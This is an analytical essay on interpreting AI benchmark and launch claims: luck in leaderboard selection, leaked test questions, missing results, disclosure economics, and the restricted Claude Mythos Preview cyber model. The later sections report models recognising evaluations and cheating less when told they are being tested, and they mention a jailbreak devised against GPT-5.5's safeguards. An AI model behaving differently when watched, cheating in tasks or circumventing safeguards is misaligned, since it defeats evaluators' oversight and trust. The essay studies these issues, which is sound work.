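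The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick scored over 100 points more than the released one. Luck on this scale can't explain a gap that large, so most of it must have come from the special tuning. Picking the luckiest of 27 versions would be much less serious than advertising a model that people couldn't download.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives its simulation result in two ways: testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, or testing 20 raises it by about 50. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, since testing more versions should produce a larger gain. Both are also far larger than the 17 to 21 points that the same calculation gives for luck alone when σ is 11. The simulated versions must have differed in quality, so part of the gain was real.

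LMArena's basketball analogy is right about that part. If the versions' true values vary with standard deviation τ (tau), the luck in the highest score is, on average,

m × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

and the real improvement is the same expression with τ² in place of σ² on top. With 27 versions, σ at 11 and τ at 20, the winner would score about 46 points above the average version. About 35 of those points would be a real improvement and 11 would be luck. When the versions are identical, the whole gain is luck.

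Retesting only the winner removes the effect of luck from its score while keeping any real improvement. The winner's first score was high partly because random errors happened to raise it. The errors in a new set of votes are as likely to lower the score as to raise it, because they played no part in the choice. In the example with identical versions, the winner would average 1300 on the retest. If the company averaged the old and new votes equally, half the exaggeration would remain and the score would average 1311. If it retested all 27 versions and picked the new winner, the winning score would again average 1322.

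LMArena is therefore also right that votes after release would reduce an advantage gained by luck, provided that there are enough of them and people don't rely on the score in the first week. But more votes would not correct for a company's training on Arena data. That training makes the model better at pleasing Arena visitors, so it would do well in the later votes too. Finding out whether it is better at anything else requires a different test.

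On a benchmark with fixed questions, σ should include only errors that differ between versions. Questions that happen to suit a whole family of models raise every version's score, and picking the best version doesn't add to that advantage.

Companies can also choose which setting to report. OpenAI described the scores in its Astra announcement as "the maximum at any effort". On ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's features, Astra scored between 98.0% and 99.9% at the five settings that used reasoning. OpenAI advertised the 99.9%, although the average across those settings was 98.7%. Choosing the best setting added about one point, whereas the choice of harness added 37, so a reader with limited time should check the harness first.

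Sometimes the company doesn't publish enough to estimate σ. Forlini found that Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it made things up, changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report didn't include the number of questions. With 100 questions, that change could easily be chance, but with 1,000 it would need another explanation, such as a change in the grading.

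### When selection helps the reader

Readers who know that a company reported the best of ten results can correct for that selection. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that, after the correction, they may know more than they would have learned from one random result.

For example, if errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten scores has a standard deviation of only 0.59σ, compared with σ for a single score, because very high values are rare. On the Arena, with σ at 11 points, one random score gives an estimate with a typical error of 11 points. Subtracting 17 from the best of ten gives a typical error of about 6.5 points, roughly the same as averaging three random scores.

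The result depends on how the errors are distributed. If a model occasionally happens to find a loophole that earns it a very high score, the errors have a long upper tail, and the highest of ten scores mostly reflects the luckiest accident. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, a standard example of a long tail, the highest of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24σ, which makes it less precise than a single random score.

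The benefit also disappears if the reader has to guess how many versions the company tried. A reader who thinks it could be one or 27 doesn't know whether to subtract nothing or 2σ, and that uncertainty is larger than the error in a single score. Ordinary Arena visitors were in this position in April 2025, since they had no way of knowing about Meta's 27 versions. Publishing all ten scores would inform readers better than disclosing only the number of versions, because the average score has an error of only 0.32σ if the versions are equally good.

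### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

Even a single honest test can produce a misleading score if the model has seen the questions or the answer key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified had both problems. It gives a model 500 real bugs to fix in open-source software, then runs tests on the repaired code. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and advised other companies to do the same.

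OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently and found that at least 59% had faulty tests, which could reject working code. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. OpenAI also found that, in some cases, leading models could reproduce the original repairs or specific task details from memory. The bugs and their repairs were public, so they were probably in the models' training data.

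These faults push scores in opposite directions, but they don't simply cancel out. The faulty tasks in OpenAI's sample make up about 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every solution that didn't match the unstated details, a model that wrote perfect code without having seen the answers would score about 84%. A model that remembered the expected function name could pass those tests. By early 2026 the best models were scoring around 80%, close to that limit, where a higher score might reflect better memory instead of better programming.

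Testing a model on new questions is the most direct way to check for leakage. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may have been harder, so leakage may not account for the whole drop. But the 39.0% is a better guide to how Astra would perform on next month's flaws, and Astra still scored higher than Sol on the new version.

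Keeping test questions off the public internet reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out. ARC Prize doesn't publish its "semi-private" puzzles, but it has to send them to companies' servers to test their models, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this carries some risk.

A benchmark that combines many datasets may seem safer, because a developer would have to train on more of them to reach the top. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many datasets that would take in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* They treated each dataset as a voter that ranks the models, and training on a dataset as a bribe that moves the developer's model to the top of that voter's list. They then counted the bribes each model would need to win.

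The number of datasets a model would have to train on depends on how the benchmark combines its results. For BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 datasets and 4,507 models, the median model would have to train on 13 datasets if the leaderboard used average scores, and 22 if it used the mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats on each dataset. For MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the medians were 16 subjects with average scores and 44.5 with the mean win rate.

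A win rate is harder to manipulate because it doesn't depend on the size of each win. Suppose a model scores 60% on a dataset and already beats eight of its ten rivals there. If its developer trains it on the answers until it scores 100%, the 40-point gain could make up for slightly worse scores on many other datasets. Its win rate there rises only from 80% to 100%. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under win-rate scoring, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because a developer doesn't need the cheapest set.

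These figures describe a typical model, and most of the 4,507 models are far from the top. A company already in second place may need to train on only one or two datasets to take first. The calculation also assumes that training on a dataset is enough to win it, and it doesn't measure how often companies cheat. It is most useful to people who design leaderboards, but it also gives readers a reason to check the results on individual datasets, since a model that leads only because of a huge advantage on two of them deserves suspicion.

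### What to find out before comparing two scores

The conditions below should match for both scores, or the reader should know roughly how much each difference matters.

| Condition | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Model | Did the company test the version that people can use? |
| Questions | Which edition of the benchmark was it, how many questions did it have, and has anyone corrected them since? |
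| Exposure | Could the developer have trained on the questions, or used them to choose between designs? |
| Harness | What tools did the model have, and what could it remember between steps? |
| Computing | What were the reasoning level, the token limit and the cost per task? |
| Attempts | Is this the result of one try, the best of several or a majority vote? |
| Unfinished tasks | Did the tester count them as wrong or leave them out? |
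| Grading | Who or what marked the answers, and by which rules? |
| Selection | How many versions, settings and runs did the company try, and did it retest the winner? |
| Margin of error | How far would the score move if someone repeated the test? |

Companies rarely publish all of this. When a condition is missing, the reader can look for any model that someone has tested both ways, as ARC Prize did with Astra's harness. Changing the harness moved Astra's score by 37 points, so if one model leads another by 20 points on ARC-AGI-3 and the harnesses are unknown, the reader can't tell which model is better.

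## Reading what the announcement leaves out

A reader can adjust a published score for its test conditions, but a company can also leave a score out. A missing score may mean that the model did poorly or that the company never ran the test.

### Why silence should give bad results away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (in *Good News and Bad News*) independently argued that a seller should find it almost impossible to hide bad news. Suppose AI models are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each company knows its model's quality and can publish proof of it, but can't fake the proof. Customers at first assume that a company that publishes nothing has a model of average quality, 50.

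Every company with a model above 50 then gains by publishing. Once they all have, only companies below 50 are silent, and customers lower their estimate of a silent company's model to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing too, which lowers the estimate to 12.5. After six rounds it is below 1, and nearly every company has published. Economists call this unraveling. Customers who understand the logic can assume the worst of a silent company from the start.

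The argument holds only if customers know that the company has a result, publishing it has no downside for the company, and customers draw the right conclusion from silence. AI launches often fail to meet one or more of these conditions.

### When the company may not have run the test

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines what happens when a company might have nothing to publish and can't prove it. A company with a bad result can then pass for one with no result.

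Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a company ran no test. Let t be the score below which companies keep quiet. The silent companies are then a mixture. Those that ran no test make up 30% of all companies and are worth 50 on average. Those with a score below t make up 0.7 × t/100 of all companies and are worth t/2 on average. A company that scored exactly t gains nothing by publishing, so readers' estimate for a silent company must also equal t:

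t = (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × t/100 × t/2) / (0.3 + 0.7 × t/100)

The solution is about 35. In general, if p is the chance that a company ran no test,

t = 100 × √p / (1 + √p)

| Chance that the company ran no test | Scores that stay hidden | Share of silent companies hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 9 | 90% |
| 5% | Below 18 | 78% |
| 30% | Below 35 | 45% |
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |

If an announcement omits a well-known test that is easy to run, that is a bad sign, because the company almost certainly ran it. Omitting a test that takes weeks of expert labour is a much weaker sign. The calculation assumes that companies that didn't run a test would have scored about average. But a company may avoid a test because it expects to do badly, so not having run it can also be a bad sign.

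### When publishing has a price

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) keeps the assumption that everyone knows the company has a result, but makes publication costly. The details of a test might help competitors, for example by revealing how much computing a model needed to reach a certain score. Suppose publication costs a company as much as losing c points of perceived quality. A company that scored t would be left with t − c if it published, and customers would value it at t/2 if it kept quiet. The two are equal when

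t = 2c

With a cost of 10 points, companies therefore withhold every score below 20, and with a cost of 25, they withhold the whole bottom half. At 50 or more, nobody publishes. So a company may stay silent about a respectable model, although silent companies still have worse models on average than those that publish.

That last conclusion depends on all laboratories having the same amount to lose by publishing. If the best laboratory has the most to lose, as it does when it publishes downloadable weights, some of the laboratories that stay silent will be among the strongest. Laboratories can also have reason to withhold findings about dangerous abilities, because the news itself may do harm.

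### Readers who trust silence too much

Even if publishing is free and everyone knows that the result exists, readers may not be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Since every sender had a number and could report it for free, the theory predicts that only senders with a 1 would ever stay silent.

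Senders reported good numbers but withheld bad ones. They withheld more when they expected receivers to guess generously, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was missing, unless they had repeatedly been told what the withheld numbers were.

Generous guesses about silent senders give those with low values a reason to stay silent. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender says nothing, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent. Those senders average 1.5, so the receivers' guess is one point too high.

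Readers of AI launches seldom get the feedback that would teach them to be warier, because a missing score may never be published. The economics site VoxEU draws the lesson that policymakers should help customers to understand "the sound of silence". But AI companies can have innocent reasons for leaving out a score, which the game ruled out, so a reader who learned from it to assume the worst about every missing score would often be wrong.

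### A procedure for finding missing results

There are hundreds of AI benchmarks, and no company reports them all, so a reader can infer nothing from the absence of an obscure one. To find the omissions that matter, the reader needs a list of expected tests, preferably made before looking at the new results.

1. List the tests that the company reported at its previous launch.
2. Add the ones that its competitors and well-known outside testers report.
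3. Compare the list with the new table. Mark missing tests, missing scores for competing models, missing competitors, and tests with a new version or new settings.
4. For each gap, estimate the chance that the company has the result. A cheap test, or one that it ran on a similar model, makes this likely.
5. Look for an innocent reason. The test may be faulty, or so easy that every model gets nearly full marks.
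6. Look for someone else who has published the missing score.

The fifth step can clear a company of suspicion. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it published its evidence against the benchmark, which is more convincing than quietly dropping a test when a new model does badly on it.

### The gaps in the GPT-6 Astra table

The table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 has 40 rows, each with a score for Astra. It also has columns for Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three of Anthropic's Claude models, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sol's column has 38 scores, so progress since the last model is easy to follow. A reader would still need the table from Sol's launch to find out whether OpenAI had dropped any tests.

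The competitors' columns have many more gaps. Claude Fable 5.1 has scores in only 17 rows, even though it ranks highest of the models in the table on an overall index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3.8 Flash has scores in eight. Thirteen rows have no competitor scores, although several of those are OpenAI's internal tests or involve its own safety features.

The announcement leaves out Meta entirely. The AI software company Vellum reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% on DeepSWE, a coding test on which Astra scored 74.1%. The omission changes which model came first on that test, but the difference is too small to matter much to a buyer.

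OpenAI reported some of Astra's losses. At least one Claude model beats Astra in five rows, including Artificial Analysis's overall index and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. But OpenAI gave no Humanity's Last Exam score for Sol, Astra's predecessor, so readers can see that Astra trails the Claude models on that test but not whether it improved on Sol.

Some blanks have ordinary explanations. Fable 5.1 has no score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. According to a footnote, Anthropic had tested that model with modified tasks and grading, so its number would not have been comparable with Astra's. OpenAI could have run the official test on Fable 5.1 itself, but copying a score from a competitor's document takes much less work than producing one.

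The more interesting blanks are in six rows where the older Claude Fable 5 has a score and Fable 5.1 does not. In one, an index of coding agents, Fable 5 is already slightly ahead of Astra. For the other five, a reader can calculate how much Fable 5.1 would have to improve on Fable 5 to overtake Astra.

| Test | Astra | Fable 5 | Gain Fable 5.1 would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 91.5% | 87.4% | 4.1 points |
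| ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7% | 87.3% | 5.4 points |
| Internal data science tasks | 40.9% | 34.7% | 6.2 points |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 48.7% | 10.6 points |
| Internal design tasks | 50.0% | 35.8% | 14.2 points |

The internal data science test deserves the most attention. OpenAI had already run this test on Fable 5, and it ran another internal test, which involved moving databases, on Fable 5.1. OpenAI could therefore probably have run the data science test on Fable 5.1 without much trouble, unless the model came out too late.

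Fable 5.1 gained more than 6.2 points over the earlier Fable model in five of the 16 other capability rows that have scores for both. Before considering OpenAI's motives, a reader might put the chance that Fable 5.1 beats Astra on data science at 5 in 16, or 31%. If OpenAI were twice as likely to leave out a defeat as a victory (an invented figure), the odds would rise from 5:11 to 10:11, a probability of 48%. For the design tasks, the same method gives 2 in 16, or 12.5%, before the adjustment and 22% after it. The missing scores are a reason to doubt that Astra is the best model for data science, but not enough to conclude that it isn't.

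Later news can help fill in a missing result. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. If the September score still stands, Fable 5.2 scored about 59.0%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra. The earlier Fable 5.1 was probably no better, so leaving out its score probably did not hide a clear defeat for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is a little uncertain because Fable 5.2's result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model.

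The table also leaves out some results for Astra. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions, including not to create unnecessary test files and to follow each project's conventions. OpenAI said it had not optimised them for the test, and they resemble the ones Astra receives in its coding product. But OpenAI didn't report a score without them. On the main version of the test, Astra scored 53.3%, compared with 53.5% for Fable 5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5, so even a small effect from the instructions could change the size of the gap or the order of the models.

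Journalists also select which of a company's results to report. Newsroom America's account of the GPT-6.2 launch mentions two tests on which OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2, and Astra won both. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) confirms that Astra led on a test of scientific work, but puts Fable 5.2 ahead overall and on tests of physics reasoning and factual knowledge. The news account also omits ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and ExploitBench, which OpenAI had emphasised in September. OpenAI may have included them in its full results, and if it did stop emphasising them, that may be because GPT-6 Astra had left almost no room for improvement on any of them. A reader should look for gaps in the company's own table, because a journalist may have left out a test that the company reported.

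### Missing and late documentation

Companies also publish system cards or model cards, documents that describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

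The fall exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers revised their criteria and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But most companies that appeared in both editions scored lower. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. In 2025, at least one company, AI21 Labs, stopped disclosing the computing and energy it used for training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

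If unraveling worked, every company would have to disclose about as much as IBM does. Instead, the five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed more, perhaps because their customers ask them to. A high score is evidence of openness but provides little evidence of how capable a company's models are.

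An omission is most informative when other companies have disclosed the same information. No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. That is a reason to treat leakage as possible in all of them, but not to trust one less than another. If three of them started publishing the figure, a fourth company's omission would be suspicious.

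A company may also have disclosed the missing information privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined 13 organisations, found uneven progress in public documentation, and warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure. A regulator may have seen a result that the public has not, so a gap in the public documents is weak evidence that the company ran no test.

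Dye's calculation suggests that readers should become more suspicious the longer a document is late. On launch day, they might give a 30% chance that a company is still finishing its tests, and value its silence at 35. Two months later, that chance may be only 5%, and the value of silence falls to 18. By then many customers have already chosen a model, so even a complete document can come too late to inform their decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) avoided this problem by coming out on launch day, 17 November. Its change log should also make later corrections easier to find than the edits to the GPT-6 Astra announcement that Forlini had to reconstruct from saved copies.

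### Long documents without the decisive figure

A long document published on time can still omit the number a reader needs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, describes an exercise in which experts used the model to work on biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second, more serious threshold for biological risk.

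Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that conclusion but objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what result would have led to a different one. The 15-day figure shows that Mythos 5.2 saved the experts about 1.8 times as much work as Opus 5.5 did, but not how close it is to the threshold. If the threshold were 20 days, another 1.8-fold improvement would cross it. If it were 100 days, it would take four. Anthropic may have good reason not to rely on a single number, but it could still describe a set of results that would count as crossing the threshold.

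The same card has a gap in its section on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

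The size of that effect matters more than its frequency. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of all audits (an invented number), and only in the 57% where awareness of the test made no difference. Its real rate of misbehaviour could be about 1.8%, if without that awareness it would have misbehaved at the same rate in the remaining 43%, or as high as 44%, if it would have misbehaved in all of them.

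Outsiders produced a first estimate within a few days. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. These results are tentative, and they probably overstate the usual effect because peralice chose the change of wording that had been most revealing in earlier work.

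The figure Anthropic left out would not necessarily have made its model look worse, because awareness of a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

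Readers who know only that the figure is missing therefore can't tell which way to correct Anthropic's safety results, so they should widen the range of plausible values in both directions. OpenAI says it is starting to track the difference between tests and real use. If it publishes that figure regularly, other companies will find it harder to argue that nobody can measure it.

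## Reading restricted releases and warnings of danger

A company may withhold a model because it performed alarmingly well. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the public could not use it because it was too good at finding and attacking weaknesses in software. A company may restrict a model out of caution, for publicity, because it is short of computing power, or for several of these reasons at once, and the announcement looks much the same in each case.

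Withholding a model doesn't pass Spence's test for an informative act, because a weak laboratory loses less by doing it than a strong one does. Suppose a laboratory gains 8 when people believe it has a dangerously capable model. A strong laboratory that withholds its model loses 10 in sales and ends up 2 worse off. A weak one loses only 1, because few people would have paid for its model, and ends up 7 ahead. A reader therefore has to look at what comes with the restriction, such as whether the laboratory lets qualified outsiders use the model and gives its findings to people who can check them.

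OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company worried that people would use it to produce misleading or abusive writing in bulk, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused it of seeking publicity. The outcome doesn't show whether they were right, because misuse may have been rare for many reasons. But OpenAI published the full model within nine months of calling it too dangerous to publish, which gave people a reason to doubt the next such warning.

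### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

Anthropic made three claims, which need separate evidence. The first was about discovery, which means finding flaws that an attacker could use. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The second was about exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The third was about exclusivity. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected another company to release a model with similar abilities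 in six to 18 months.

Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic did publish digital fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove it had them. The count of thousands is also partly an extrapolation. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic had sent them the flaws that looked most severe, not a random sample, so the other reports may be less reliable.

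Carlini and colleagues disclosed more about cost than a staged demo usually does. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $50. They added that it was one of a thousand runs, that nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed, and that the runs together cost just under $20,000 and found several dozen other problems.

Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to the model, including the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview that Ding cites. Altman had reason to say this about a competitor's model whether it was ordinary or exceptional, so the remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The developer Willison was not a partner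 and so could not use the model, but he thought the risks were credible and the delay reasonable.

### What the British tests showed

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, had its own access to Mythos Preview. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

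The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed a second simulation, which involved an industrial control system.

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert challenges and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview had scored 73% in the first report. The gap between the models and the gap between Mythos Preview's two scores are both within the margin of error. Ten attempts provide very little evidence about a small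 difference between models. If two models each had a 25% chance of completing the attack, their totals would differ by at least one about 79% of the time.

The comparison also depended on which version of Mythos Preview the institute had tested. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three successes for the earlier version, and the industrial attack in three of ten. GPT-5.5 had now completed the network attack three times. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally capable versions would split their nine successes at least this heavily in the newer one's favor about 18% of the time. But the newer version also passed a simulation that no other model had completed, which makes a real improvement more likely. The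 Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic's partners had received this stronger version. The first independent results had therefore understated the restricted model, whereas OpenAI's results had overstated o3 because the company tested a stronger version than it sold.

### What smaller models could find

A different objection was that other models could have made Mythos Preview's discoveries. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and showed it to eight small, cheap models. All eight spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort, who works for AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding and fixing flaws, concluded that the system around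 a model matters more than the model. He acknowledged that he had not tested whether small models could find these flaws in a whole codebase or build working attacks.

A critic then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw after the code had been repaired. Fort tested six models on both versions, three times each, and published the results. The models flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. An alarm from this group therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 (18/18 divided by 12/18). If one function in 1,000 contained such a flaw, models with these error rates would flag it along with about 666 sound functions, and someone would have to check them all. One of the six models made no mistakes, which is promising, but three runs on each version are too few to show that it is reliable.

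Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether models could locate the flawed code themselves, a step that Fort's test had done for them. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models, including three leading commercial ones, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. Each model had eight tries per flaw, and none of the 80 attempts produced a complete and correct answer. When Semgrep narrowed the task to the single function containing the flaw, most of the models did much better. This suggests that a large part of the difficulty is knowing where to look.

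Semgrep's eight failed runs also don't show that another model would never find the flaw. A model with a 5% chance of finding it on each run would fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time. Anthropic had made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, although these were spread over many files, so Mythos Preview may have needed only a few on the right one. All three companies reached conclusions that suit what they sell. Anthropic emphasised the model, AISLE the system around it, and Semgrep the combination of models with software that first picks out suspicious code. This is a reason to look at what each experiment measured rather than dismiss all three.

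### Which claims survived

The exploitation claim is the best supported. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview scored much higher on tests where scores were not already near the maximum.

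The evidence supports a weaker form of the discovery claim. Mythos Preview clearly found many real flaws, but how much better it was than earlier models is uncertain. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, which also paid for much more searching, so Epoch could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model. On curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than those tools.

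A fairer comparison gives models the same task. The security company XBOW did this and found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Mythos Preview therefore probably found more flaws per attempt, but not clearly more per dollar.

The claim of exclusivity held up worst. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought exclusivity had gone within five weeks, citing the British results and noting that anyone could use GPT-5.5. Epoch explains that this went too far, because some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models already scored close to the maximum. But even Mythos Preview's lead in exploitation probably lasted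 less time than Anthropic had expected. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the original ExploitBench, one of the tests that had separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, though leaked answers may have helped it.

The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against malicious requests, so the lack of a wave of attacks after its release is some evidence about the model with safeguards, but much weaker evidence about the same model without them. Some sceptics took it as evidence that Mythos Preview would have been safe to release too. The safeguards on GPT-5.5 were imperfect. In six hours, the British institute devised a jailbreak, a way of getting round them, that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given the institute. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards.

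### Why Anthropic held the model back

Evidence that a model is strong doesn't show why its developer withheld it. The three usual explanations predict different things about how a restriction works and how it ends.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | The company opens access once it can block dangerous uses | Anthropic released a version with safeguards two months later |
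| Shortage of computing | The company restricts harmless uses too, and opens access as costs fall | The first restriction covered every use, and the later version cost less relative to Anthropic's other models |
| Advertising | The company publicises more than defenders need, while investors or customers are deciding | Anthropic published impressive results, and the later release followed its filing for a share sale |

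In April Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but wanted to offer similar models widely once it had suitable safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the new, restricted Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A wider release with safeguards, announced in advance, is what we would expect if Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview out of caution. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, also name the model's skill at building complete attacks as a main reason for the restriction. Outsiders later confirmed that skill, which is at least consistent with the stated reason.

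A shortage of computing may have contributed. The Decoder raised this possibility after the April release, and reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as Anthropic's Opus models. Fable 5 cost only twice as much. Anthropic's costs might have fallen or its supply of chips grown, but it could also have lowered the price to attract customers. A shortage would also reduce the sales a laboratory loses by withholding a model for publicity. In the earlier example, a strong laboratory gave up 10 in sales. If it had too few chips to serve most of those customers, it might give up only 3, and the gain of 8 from people's belief would leave it 5 ahead.

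The timing offers some support for the advertising explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for a public share sale. But Anthropic did not fully control the first announcement, because Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak. Once the public knew that a more powerful model existed, Anthropic had to describe it or let others do so.

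More than one of these explanations can be true. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic sincerely believes its warnings and that its safety policies also happen to be good for business. If so, the company's caution can be sincere even when it brings a commercial benefit, though the company may still have misjudged the danger.

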